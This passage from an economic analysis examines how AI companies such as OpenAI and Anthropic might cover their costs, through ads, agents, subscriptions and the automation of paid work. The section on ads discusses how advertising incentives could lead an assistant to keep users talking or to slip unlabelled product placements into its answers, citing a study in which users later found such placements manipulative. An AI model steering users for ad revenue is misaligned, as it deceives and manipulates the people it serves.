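Anthropic's subscriptions include the Team and Enterprise plans for businesses as well as the Pro and Max plans for individuals, so consumers bring in less than 22% of its revenue, and possibly much less. All subscriptions together covered only 37% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first nine months of 2026, so consumer subscriptions covered less than that.

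Usage pricing removes the problem that heavy users create on flat plans. In the third quarter, Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Claude Code users on the same plan cost about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500 a month. An individual with the same usage would pay at most $200 a month for a Max plan.

Anthropic counts the computing for free users as a sales and marketing expense, so any gross margin it reports on this basis will leave out the cost of serving them. Sales and marketing came to $3.8 billion in the first half, about a quarter of revenue. That total also includes advertising, staff and fees to cloud partners, so serving free users probably cost far less.

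Anthropic says in its prospectus that software developers and other individuals start using Claude on their own and then persuade their employers to buy it. It lists as a risk that companies with stronger consumer products could win these people first. If a free account later leads to a large contract, the contract counts as business revenue, even though the consumer product helped to win it. Consumer revenue may therefore understate what the consumer product is worth to the company.

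### Does a model earn back what it cost to develop?

An AI company can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable. Suppose it spends $1 billion to develop a model, which brings in $2 billion the following year after the costs of serving and selling it. If the company spends $5 billion on the next model during that year, it reports a loss of $3 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used an argument like this to explain why AI companies' losses make their business look worse than it is. The argument is sound if models earn back their development cost before newer ones replace them.

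Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that GPT-5 did not repay its development cost while it was OpenAI's leading model, from August to December 2025. It put revenue from all of the company's products in that period at about $6 billion. Roughly half went on inference, which left about $3 billion before marketing and staff costs. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in just the four months before GPT-5's launch.

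At the same rate of about $0.75 billion a month, GPT-5 would have needed nearly seven months to repay the $5 billion, but it had about four. How much of the research to charge to one model is a matter of judgement. Some of it surely helped later models or went into other products, and leaving out that share would improve GPT-5's record. But GPT-5 also drew on some research from before those four months, and adding that spending would make its record look worse.

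A simpler comparison, using the audited accounts, is between one year's gross profit and the previous year's spending on research and development. It does not depend on when a particular model came out. OpenAI's gross profit of $5.57 billion in 2025 was 71% of its research and development spending in 2024. Its quarterly figures suggest revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, if the last quarter is flat. At that revenue, it would need a gross margin of 55% for its gross profit to match its 2025 research and development spending. OpenAI may be close to earning back one year's research spending in the following year, though this again leaves out marketing and administration, which cost $7.3 billion in 2025.

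A similar calculation for Anthropic can include research and other operating costs. The company lost about $7.7 billion in 2025, excluding the charge for convertible notes, according to a figure from The Information that Parekh cites. It earned back more than half of that in the first nine months of 2026, when its adjusted operating income was about $4.2 billion after that year's research costs. The adjusted figure leaves out share-based pay.

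Each model has only a short time to bring in revenue. Lorica points out that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the six months before September. A company could sell each model for longer by releasing new ones less often, but customers who switch this readily between Anthropic's own models might also switch to a competitor's. Calling training a one-off investment is therefore misleading.

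### What the difference between the two companies proves

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and is close to break-even, while OpenAI started with consumers and still loses more than it earns. Dina and Nolan's adjusted results show how far apart the companies are. Anthropic's dollar results are calculated from its revenue and margins. The difference between the two companies does not by itself show that only businesses can pay for AI assistants.

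| | Revenue | Adjusted operating result | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | −$10.1 billion | −150% |
| OpenAI, third quarter | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion | −109% |
| Anthropic, second quarter | $11.6 billion | +$2.2 billion | 19% |
| Anthropic, third quarter | $17.0 billion | +$2.5 billion | 15% |

The companies count sales through cloud partners differently. When a customer buys $1 of Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue and the partner's fee as a marketing cost. For a similar sale, OpenAI would record only its share, which is about 20 cents in an example from Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

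This makes Anthropic look larger, but it isn't why Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came through those partners. Their fees were part of its $3.8 billion in sales and marketing expenses, so subtracting them would reduce its revenue from $16.3 billion to no less than $12.5 billion. Reducing third-quarter revenue by the same 23% would leave about $13 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion.

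OpenAI's revenue would not rise much under Anthropic's method either. Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025. If all of this was a 20% share of sales, counting those sales in full would have added about $1.2 billion, or 9%, to OpenAI's 2025 revenue. In both cases, costs change by the same amount as revenue, so the operating result in dollars stays the same.

Spending explains much more of the gap. In the third quarter, OpenAI's adjusted costs were about $20.9 billion and Anthropic's about $14.4 billion. Their adjusted results differed by $13.4 billion, with about half the difference coming from OpenAI's higher costs and half from its lower revenue. Part of the extra cost comes from serving far more free users, but the 2025 figures show that OpenAI spends most on research. It could be spending more because its plans are more ambitious or because it is less efficient. Neither reason has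 much to do with whether its customers are consumers.

Growth matters even more. Anthropic already earned most of its revenue from businesses in 2025, yet its loss of $7.7 billion was 168% of its revenue, while OpenAI's operating loss was 160% of its revenue. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a slightly larger loss for Anthropic, apparently for the same year. At the end of 2025, a comparison of the two companies would have shown no sign that having business customers reduced an AI company's losses relative to its revenue.

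Anthropic's revenue then grew much faster than its costs. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while its spending on computing was four times as high. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times what it had been a year earlier. If Anthropic's revenue had also only tripled by then, it would have been about $4 billion, less than half of what the company spent on computing that quarter.

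The type of customer probably contributed to this growth. A business that pays by usage can increase its spending tenfold, while a consumer on a $20 plan still pays $20. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier, was about 900%. The company excludes Pro and Max subscribers from this measure because their price is fixed. But Anthropic's early lead in coding agents could also explain a good part of the year's growth. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third as OpenAI's new models caught up.

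OpenAI's own experience is somewhat better evidence, because the comparison is of one company at different times. Its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, total revenue grew by almost half, and the adjusted loss shrank relative to revenue. OpenAI also cut prices and released new models that summer, so the shift towards business customers was not the only cause. In December, Brockman told staff to judge projects by the revenue they would bring in soon rather than by measures such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue". Staff are to plan around the next six months, so consumer projects that attract users first and earn money later may now be harder to get approved.

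## Can advertising, consumer agents or higher prices bring in enough?

OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion is roughly $34 billion short of its adjusted costs at their third-quarter pace. If costs and business revenue did not change, OpenAI would need roughly another $34 billion a year from consumers to pass test 2. It would probably need more, because its costs are still rising.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

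OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and people on the Free and Go plans see them. Sam Altman had earlier called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort", as Landymore recalled in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, defended the ads as a way to serve people who can't pay, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). In January, OpenAI promised not to show ads to users it believes are under 18, or beside conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

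A language model infers what a ChatGPT user wants from several turns of the conversation, and advertisers then compete in an auction to show that user an ad, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). ChatGPT labels the winning ad and keeps it separate from the answer. Most campaigns now bid for clicks or for results such as purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

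OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* reports that annualised ad revenue rose from $100 million in March to $1 billion at the end of August. Advertisers could buy ChatGPT ads from only one country in April, but from 63 by late September (Rijo, *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, 2026). In early December, Sarah Friar said annualised ad revenue had been $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026).

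The $3 billion run rate may not last. A company can calculate a run rate from a single day, and OpenAI declined to explain its method, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). If OpenAI used Cyber Monday alone, it sold about $8.2 million of ads on one of the busiest shopping days of the year, compared with about $5.5 million on an ordinary day before the holidays.

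Even if ad revenue grew steadily between these dates and stayed at the $3 billion pace through December, OpenAI would earn a little under $1 billion from ads in 2026. It had promised $2.5 billion in the first year and $100 billion in the fifth (Battelle, 2026, *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*).

About 1.1 billion people use ChatGPT each week without paying. The table compares ChatGPT's ad revenue per person with that of Meta and Google, the two largest sellers of online ads. Meta's figures come from its 2025 results. Google's are scaled up from one quarter, as reported in *Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%* (Rijo, 2026). Google doesn't publish its total number of users, so the 4 billion used here is an assumption.

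| | Ad revenue per year | Users | Per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, August pace | $1 billion | 1.1 billion a week | $0.90 |
| ChatGPT, before the holidays | $2 billion | 1.1 billion a week | $1.80 |
| ChatGPT, after Cyber Monday | $3 billion | 1.1 billion a week | $2.70 |
| Meta, 2025 | $196 billion | 3.58 billion a day | $55 |
| Google, third-quarter pace | $328 billion | 4 billion (assumed) | $82 |

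Ads already help OpenAI pass test 1. At the pre-holiday pace, they bring in about 15 cents a month per free user, and serving that user's text chats probably costs 10 to 25 cents. Ads may therefore pay for much of the free service, before counting the cost of selling them. But to raise the whole $34 billion from ads, OpenAI would need about $31 a year from each free user, or 17 times the pre-holiday pace.

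### What it would take to earn as much as Meta

Ad revenue per user depends on three things:

revenue per user = messages × share of answers with an ad × price per ad view

In August 2026, ads appeared on 4.47% of US ChatGPT queries, with no more than one per answer, according to data from the search advertising firm Adthena (Rijo, *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries*, 2026). At that rate, someone who sends 107 messages a month, the average in mid-2025, would see about 57 ads a year. The price of a thousand ad views had fallen from $60 to $25 in ten weeks (Stan, *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*, 2026). At the lower price, those 57 ads would bring in $1.43 a year, which is close to what OpenAI actually earns.

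| Messages per month | Answers with an ad | Price per thousand views | Ad revenue per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 4.47% | $25 | $1.43 |
| 107 | 20% | $25 | $6.42 |
| 107 | 40% | $25 | $12.84 |
| 107 | 40% | $60 | $30.82 |
| 200 | 40% | $60 | $57.60 |

OpenAI would reach the $31 if two in five answers carried an ad and the price returned to its original level. To match Meta, it would also need people to send nearly twice as many messages.

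What people talk about limits the number of ads. In the 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, only about 2% of messages asked about products to buy. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that use has since become more personal and that advice has overtaken writing as the main use. More personal use may suit advertisers, but many personal requests, such as help with wording an apology, give them little to sell.

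Ad prices depend on what advertisers get for their money, and the early results are mixed. Visits from ChatGPT ads earned advertisers less than visits from search ads, according to *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads* (Southern, 2026). MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted that advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that the ads weren't performing shortly before OpenAI announced its first $1 billion. OpenAI's own example is an online shop that made three dollars of sales for every dollar it spent on ads. If that shop keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, it earned 90 cents for each dollar of ads, a loss unless the new customers came back.

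Advertising revenue also depends on where users live. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned $68.44 per user in the US and Canada but $5.52 in Asia and the Pacific. ChatGPT is growing fastest in poorer countries, where advertisers pay less for each view.

Battelle thinks OpenAI will find it much harder to grow than Google and Facebook did. Less than 5% of marketing budgets went to digital ads in 2001, so those companies could grow for years as advertisers moved money out of print and television. Today the share is over 70%, and Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple receive 63% of digital spending. Battelle calculates that even if OpenAI matched Google's early growth, it would fall $67 billion short of its target, leaving about $33 billion in the fifth year. That would nearly cover today's gap, but not until around 2030, when OpenAI's costs will presumably be much higher.

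Not all of OpenAI's ad revenue has to come from rivals, because the ad market is still growing. *Amazon starts selling ads inside ChatGPT to its own advertisers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry group, raised its forecast for growth in US ad spending in 2026 to 12.3%. Large rivals can also bring OpenAI business. Amazon, according to the same article, is testing a service in the US that lets its advertisers buy space in ChatGPT.

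### Do ads bend the answers?

Anthropic refuses to carry ads in Claude, and mocked OpenAI's decision to carry them in Super Bowl commercials. In *Claude is a space to think* (2026), it promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers. It argued that if someone mentioned having trouble sleeping, an assistant that depended on ads would have a reason to look for something to sell them as well as for the cause. Even ads kept separate from the answers, it said, would give a company an incentive to keep people in conversation longer.

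OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see private conversations. It also says its measures of users' trust have stayed strong, but it published no figures.

OpenAI could keep that promise in every answer and still feel the pressure Anthropic describes, because it also decides how the next model behaves. Suppose a version of ChatGPT that asks more questions about what people plan to buy would raise ad revenue by 5%. At the pre-holiday pace, that increase would be worth $100 million a year, which OpenAI can easily turn down. If ads brought in $34 billion, it would be worth $1.7 billion. OpenAI would be most tempted if advertising became large enough to solve its financial problem.

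Users may not notice if ads move into a chatbot's answers. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang and colleagues tested this with 179 people. Participants struggled to spot product placements in the replies. They rated replies with unlabelled ads higher than replies without ads, but found the ads manipulative once they learned about them. Unlike the unlabelled ads in the experiment, ChatGPT's are currently labelled and separate from its answers, but OpenAI plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach its users.

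Refusing ads costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic has far fewer free users to support and earns most of its money from businesses. Anthropic could still allow ads later, and has promised only to explain its reasons if it does.

### Shopping commissions and personal agents

An assistant could also take a share of the purchases it helps with. OpenAI tried this in September 2025 with Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside a chat and charged the sellers a fee. It scaled the feature back in March 2026 and left more of the checkout to retailers.

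Commissions on purchases look unlikely to bring in enough. At an illustrative commission of 3%, OpenAI would need to handle about $1.1 trillion of purchases a year to earn $34 billion, which is close to the $1.2 trillion or so that Americans spent online in 2024. If each free user bought $100 of goods a year through ChatGPT, the same commission would bring in $3.3 billion, about as much as ads do now. Some of that would replace ad revenue, because a retailer that has paid for the click will be reluctant to pay again for the sale. Commissions also create much the same conflict of interest as ads, because the assistant's owner earns more when the assistant recommends a shop that pays.

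Personal agents are a better reason to charge consumers more. OpenAI's Dots can detect a flight change in someone's email and rebook the hotel. People may well pay more for this than for chat. If OpenAI has 80 million consumer subscribers, each would have to pay about $35 more a month to raise $34 billion.

The extra service could use up that money. An agent task costs roughly 12 cents on rented chips, so ten tasks a day cost $36 a month, slightly more than the price increase. Three tasks a day cost about $11 a month, which leaves the company $24 of the increase. These figures exclude the cost of each Dot's dedicated cloud computer.

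An agent that acts without being asked can be expensive to run even if its user rarely thinks about it. If it checks an inbox every 15 minutes and reads 10,000 new tokens each time, its 2,880 checks a month cost nearly $10 at the earlier estimate for input tokens. OpenAI can reduce this cost by using a small model to detect whether anything needs attention, or by having the agent check less often, which makes it less useful.

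Competition may also keep the price down. Meta had already released a rival agent, Muse, by the time OpenAI added Dots to its $20 plan. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The number of accounts doesn't measure how many people use Muse regularly or would pay for it.

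Agents may also undermine advertising. When someone asks ChatGPT to suggest hotels, an ad can appear below the list, but if an agent compares the hotels and books one by itself, nobody sees an ad. A company that sells both ads and agents will have to earn more from subscriptions or commissions to make up for the lost ad revenue.

### Rivals that don't need the money

Google can give away an assistant without expecting it to pay for itself. Its Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. A ChatGPT user's text chats cost an estimated 13 cents a month. If each Gemini user costs the same, serving them all costs about $1.6 billion a year, which Google earns from advertising in less than two days.

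Google also wants to keep people on its own products because it loses the chance to show them search ads if they take their shopping questions to ChatGPT. Losing 1% of its ad revenue would cost Google $3.3 billion a year, about twice the estimated cost of serving Gemini's users. Google's AI search feature, AI Mode, has already reduced the space for search ads, and Google is extending ads in AI Mode to ten more markets, according to Rijo. Google could therefore keep the Gemini app free of ads, as it was when Stan covered the subject in June, and earn the money from search instead.

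Meta is in a similar position with Muse, because its Facebook and Instagram ads bring in far more than a chat service costs. Neither company has to break even on its assistant while it builds an audience.

OpenAI has API and business customers but no older business of this size. If it put ads on two-fifths of ChatGPT's answers, or made free chat worse to push people towards a paid plan, users could move to an assistant with no ads or better free chat. Rivals with other income therefore limit what OpenAI can earn per user, even if they don't intend to harm it.

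Google and Meta can afford to give away chat indefinitely, but they will have to charge for heavy agent use or ration it, which leaves OpenAI some room to charge for it too. Serving a billion users ten agent tasks a day each would cost about $430 billion a year, more than Google's entire ad revenue. Their shareholders may also become less patient with giving AI away, since Google's ad revenue grew by only 10.5% in the third quarter. Google's cloud business, which sells computing to other firms, grew by 103%, so Google has a profitable alternative use for its chips.

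### How much more would people pay?

Assistants are worth much more to people than they pay for them. Economists call the difference consumer surplus. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it for the US in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They asked people to choose between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for money, and users wanted $98 on average to give it up. Multiplied by 12 months and about 82 million American users, this comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024.

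The value to Americans seems to have risen since. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put it at $172 billion a year by early 2026, and found that the value to the median user had tripled in a year. OpenAI could close its $34 billion gap by collecting a fifth of that value from them alone.

OpenAI can't charge users the full value they get from AI assistants, mainly because it has free rivals. Suppose Maya, who uses ChatGPT, would want $98 to give up every AI assistant for a month. If the free version of Gemini would give her $90 of the same benefit, OpenAI can charge her at most $8. Collis and Brynjolfsson measured what people would lose without any generative AI, which is the right measure for the economy as a whole. But a single company can charge only for what makes its product better than the next best one.

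The survey method also gives higher figures than people would actually pay. People usually ask for more money to give something up than they would spend to get it, and someone on a low income may want $98 to go without an assistant but be unable to spend that much on one. The average also hides large differences between people. If two people in ten value an assistant at $300, three at $80 and five at $28, the average is $98. A company with no competitors that charged everyone the same price would earn the most at $300, but eight of the ten people would not buy.

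OpenAI already handles these differences by selling plans from $8 to $500. Whether it could raise prices depends on how many subscribers would leave. If a Plus subscriber costs $5 a month to serve, raising the price from $20 to $30 would increase OpenAI's monthly margin per subscriber from $15 to $25, before app store fees. OpenAI would make more money as long as fewer than 40% of subscribers cancelled or moved to a cheaper plan. Nobody outside the company knows how many would, but OpenAI's forecast that most Plus subscribers would move to Go suggests many people don't think Plus is worth even $12 a month more than Go.

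OpenAI has more than 100 million paid plans even though Google and others offer capable assistants for free, which is a reason not to be too pessimistic. People may stay because ChatGPT remembers their earlier conversations, because it works better for them, or out of habit. All of these let a company charge something, and an agent connected to someone's email, calendar and bank would be even harder to replace. But getting an extra $35 a month from every subscriber would require more than tripling the average consumer payment of about $15 assumed earlier, without losing anyone.

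### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, had a large audience but earned little from it. In 2025 it had about 20 million monthly users, and its chief executive expected revenue to reach an annual rate of about $50 million. That would be about $2.50 a year per monthly user from subscriptions and ads together. ChatGPT's consumer subscriptions alone bring in about $12 a year per weekly user, by the earlier estimate.

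Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The lawsuits meant legal bills and possible damages. They also affected revenue, because the company gave up part of its audience when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025.

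The sale of the platform helps to separate Character.AI's legal problems from its weak earnings. A buyer won it with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer in this kind of sale can usually take over a business without the claims against its former owner, so the price should mostly reflect what the service can earn from now on. It is less than the annual revenue the company had expected in 2025. The rushed sale, the loss of younger users and the risk of new lawsuits partly explain the low price. Forty-two state attorneys general also objected to the sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot. But if the service had been earning a healthy profit from its adult users, bidders would probably have offered much more. The lawsuits may well explain why Character.AI failed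 when it did, but it also had very little income to help it survive them.

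## Why do some argue that the money must come from paid work?

OpenAI might close its $34 billion gap with a mix of ads, agents and higher prices, but that gap includes only one company's running costs. Investors have also put enormous sums into chips and data centres, and they expect a return (test 3). Some people argue that this return can only come from money now spent on wages.

The best-known person to argue this is Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*, describes an October 2025 Bloomberg TV interview in which the interviewer asked Hinton whether spending on AI could pay off without destroying jobs. He believed that it couldn't: "to make money you're going to have to replace human labor." He made a weaker claim in a discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders, which Fortune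 (2025) reported that December. He called AI that does people's work more cheaply "one of the main sources of money" for the roughly trillion dollars going into data centres and chips, a wording that allows for other sources.

Hinton did not set out the argument in steps, but it seems to need four premises:

1. The capital committed to AI needs very large revenue. Ivezic (2026), in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, puts it at $2.5 trillion a year.
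2. Consumers will not supply that revenue. Hinton acknowledged that companies can charge for chatbots, but said job replacement is "where the big money is going to be."
3. Wages are the only pool of money large enough. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) come close to this in the founding statement of Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents. They expect most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary work.
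4. AI companies can keep enough of the wages their customers save. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Fortune (2026) that one could argue the market for products like Claude is "essentially the labor market for that work output."

Hinton makes the argument to warn about unemployment. Mechanize and Anthropic use similar reasoning to show how large their markets could be, and both benefit if investors believe it.

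### How much revenue the capital needs

Anthropic's prospectus lists $895.4 billion in purchase agreements. Lorica and Mowshowitz put the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Tully counts seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, of which Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion (70%). The three totals apparently include different agreements, so the table uses the smallest.

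| Contracts counted | Spread over | Computing cost per year | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All $630 billion | 5 years | $126 billion | $217 billion |
| All $630 billion | 10 years | $63 billion | $108 billion |
| Only the $441 billion it can't cancel | 5 years | $88 billion | $152 billion |
| Only the $441 billion it can't cancel | 10 years | $44 billion | $76 billion |

The last column assumes that Anthropic needs $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of computing, its ratio in the third quarter of 2026, when it was near break-even. If its other costs stopped growing, the $217 billion in the first row would fall to about $157 billion.

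Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so revenue would have to roughly triple in the hardest case. That is conceivable for a company whose quarterly revenue had grown 3.6-fold since the first quarter. Anthropic also had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Tully expected its share sale to raise about $100 billion more. Together these would cover half of the payments it can't avoid, so it could survive one or two disappointing years.

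OpenAI will need a lot more money from investors. According to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026), the company's internal projections show it using up about $278 billion in cash from 2026 through 2030. If it uses the cash evenly and investors want it back over the following ten years with a 10% annual return, OpenAI would have to generate about $55 billion in cash in each of those ten years. If a quarter of its revenue were left over as cash, it would need revenue of about $220 billion a year, more than four times the current rate.

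J.P. Morgan estimated in November 2025 that the AI industry would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return on the investment the bank expected through 2030. At the time, the four largest cloud companies were expected to raise their capital spending from $360 billion to $420 billion in the next fiscal year, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Ma. Spending has since grown faster than many people expected. Industry spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

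A rough calculation shows how much revenue that level of spending requires. If $1 trillion buys equipment that lasts five years, and investors want a 10% annual return, the equipment must bring in $264 billion a year. If the industry spends $1 trillion every year, it will have five years' worth of equipment in use at a time, and that equipment must bring in about $1.3 trillion a year. Revenue must also cover electricity, research and staff. J.P. Morgan's figure of $650 billion therefore now looks too low, though Ivezic's $2.5 trillion may be too high.

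AI assistants and agents don't have to earn all of this. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably doesn't go to the companies developing the most advanced models. Google and Meta, for instance, also use AI chips to rank search results and choose ads, and those businesses already make money.

### What consumers could pay

Subscription revenue is easy to compare with these requirements.

| Subscribers | Price per month | Revenue per year |
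|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $20 | $24 billion |
| 220 million, OpenAI's projection for 2030 | $20 | $53 billion |
| 1 billion | $20 | $240 billion |
| 1 billion | $54 | $650 billion |

A billion people paying $20 a month would bring in more than the $220 billion that OpenAI might need, so consumer revenue could in principle be enough for a single company. But OpenAI currently has only about a tenth that many paid plans, and many subscribers pay less than $20. For the industry as a whole, even a billion full-price subscribers would supply only about a fifth of $1.3 trillion.

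Costs would grow too. People who would pay $54 a month probably want agents, so serving them would use up much of the extra money.

The amount people say assistants are worth to them also falls short of the $650 billion. Stanford estimated this value at $172 billion a year for American consumers by early 2026, so even if AI companies could charge Americans all of it, most of the $650 billion would have to come from customers elsewhere. The value is growing quickly, though. Consumers might also pay much more for an assistant that replaced their tax adviser or their child's tutor, but that money would again come from paid work.

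The second premise therefore looks right for the industry's total investment, but it is weaker for any one company, especially one that can also sell ads.

### Why wages look like the only pool large enough

Mechanize's founders put the total pay of American workers at about $18 trillion a year and that of all workers at about $60 trillion. Anthropic's prospectus instead measures the economic value that knowledge workers generate, which it puts at more than $40 trillion a year. This figure is not directly comparable with the pay totals, because the value of someone's work can exceed their pay. On either measure, AI companies would need only a small share, since 1% of $40 trillion is $400 billion.

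Few other sources of money are on this scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* notes that listed US technology companies had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year. AI companies would have to match the whole sector's revenue to reach Ivezic's $2.5 trillion. Taking even $650 billion from existing technology budgets would displace more than a quarter of the revenue of these companies, some of which are building the data centres.

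Scientific research is another possible source, and several heads of AI companies have described it as AI's greatest promise. Two of Mechanize's founders, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argued against this view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). Their reasoning has three parts:

- Formal research contributes less to growth than people think. They attribute about 0.4 percentage points a year of US productivity growth to private and public research since 1988, while output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year. Most of the rest came from more equipment and from sources such as better management and learning on the job.
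- A company that does research keeps little of the benefit, because others copy or build on its discoveries. It therefore has less reason to pay for AI researchers than their value to society would suggest.
- Researchers' jobs are hard to automate. Erdil and Barnett judged that a model with only abstract reasoning could do six of 14 typical tasks of a medical scientist. A model that could also handle laboratory work, equipment and colleagues could probably do most other jobs too.

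Erdil and Barnett reckon that labour in general is much more valuable than research labour alone. A 1% increase in the amount of labour raises US output by about 0.6%, and employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They therefore advised AI companies to build agents that can do ordinary office work before building models that reason like Nobel laureates.

They acknowledge that past data may understate the effects of research, but they make a good case that research budgets are a small market compared with the total wage bill. But their argument is mainly about the value AI could create, and the maker of a technology often receives only a small part of the value it creates. Lorica makes the same point about the $40 trillion in Anthropic's prospectus.

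### How much of the saving AI companies can keep

The revenue from automated work depends on two things:

revenue = wages for the work AI does × share of those wages paid to AI companies

Ivezic calculates that $2.5 trillion a year corresponds to either 25 million or 250 million jobs, depending on how much of AI's value AI companies keep. These numbers fit jobs that cost $100,000 a year each, with the companies keeping all of that in the first case and a tenth of it in the second. For comparison, the US has 159 million jobs. The next table shows how much paid work AI would have to do for each revenue target, with the percentage of the world's $60 trillion in wages in brackets.

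| Revenue needed per year | AI companies keep 10% | They keep 25% | They keep 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $650 billion | $6.5 trillion (11%) | $2.6 trillion (4%) | $1.3 trillion (2%) |
| $1.3 trillion | $13 trillion (22%) | $5.2 trillion (9%) | $2.6 trillion (4%) |
| $2.5 trillion | $25 trillion (42%) | $10 trillion (17%) | $5 trillion (8%) |

Competition largely determines what share of a worker's wage an AI company can charge for doing the same work. Suppose an insurer pays a claims handler $30 per claim, and an AI agent could do the work for $1 of computing. A company with no rivals could charge nearly $30. If a second company offers an equally good agent, they will undercut each other until the price is close to $1, and the insurer will keep most of the saving. If one agent makes fewer mistakes and so saves the insurer $4 of checking per claim, its maker can charge about $5, or 17% of the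 original wage. The price depends on how much better the agent is than the next best one, just as free rivals limit what OpenAI can charge consumers.

At current prices, AI companies seem to receive a fairly small share of the wages their models save. The average prompt in Hausfather's coding log would cost about 59 cents at GPT-6.2 Sol's list prices. If that prompt saved ten minutes of work by a programmer who costs $60 an hour, OpenAI would receive 6% of the wages saved, or 1% if it saved an hour. Nobody measured how much time these prompts saved, and the share would be larger for more expensive models. But at 6%, AI would have to do about $11 trillion of paid work a year to bring in $650 billion.

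Competition already appears to be reducing prices. Fortune (2026) reported in September that buyers were starting to treat tokens as a commodity, with one company's as good as another's. It cited spending data from Ramp, which handles payments for businesses, and an index from Silicon Data that had begun to fall by June. Citadel Securities attributed the fall to a split in the market, with a few technology firms paying for the best models while the rest of the economy uses cheaper ones. If Citadel is right, AI companies charging premium prices may be unable to capture most of the money now spent on wages.

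Cheaper models also give customers more bargaining power. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, limit what providers can charge for closed models on work that both can do. Lorica expects more companies to customise open-weight models as the tools become simpler. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices in the summer of 2026.

The price of a given level of ability may also be falling faster than the 5- to 10-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues found. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI put the latest decline at 13-fold in a year. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that AI prices have fallen faster than those of any other transformative technology.

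These declines affect estimates of what the new data centres could earn. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that chips built over the next two years could run enough top-tier agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If only 20% of this computing served paying customers at today's API prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, enough to meet even Ivezic's target.

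Today's prices are unlikely to last that long, however. Gundlach and colleagues' figures suggest that each year, better software lets the same chip do about three times as much work, while the price of each unit of work falls 5- to 10-fold. A chip that keeps doing the same kind of work therefore earns 1.7 to 3.3 times less each year. After two years, Li and Bye's range would fall to between $0.2 trillion and $1.9 trillion. That assumes customers would want all the work, and Li and Bye themselves warn that there may be a glut of agents.

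### What could keep prices up

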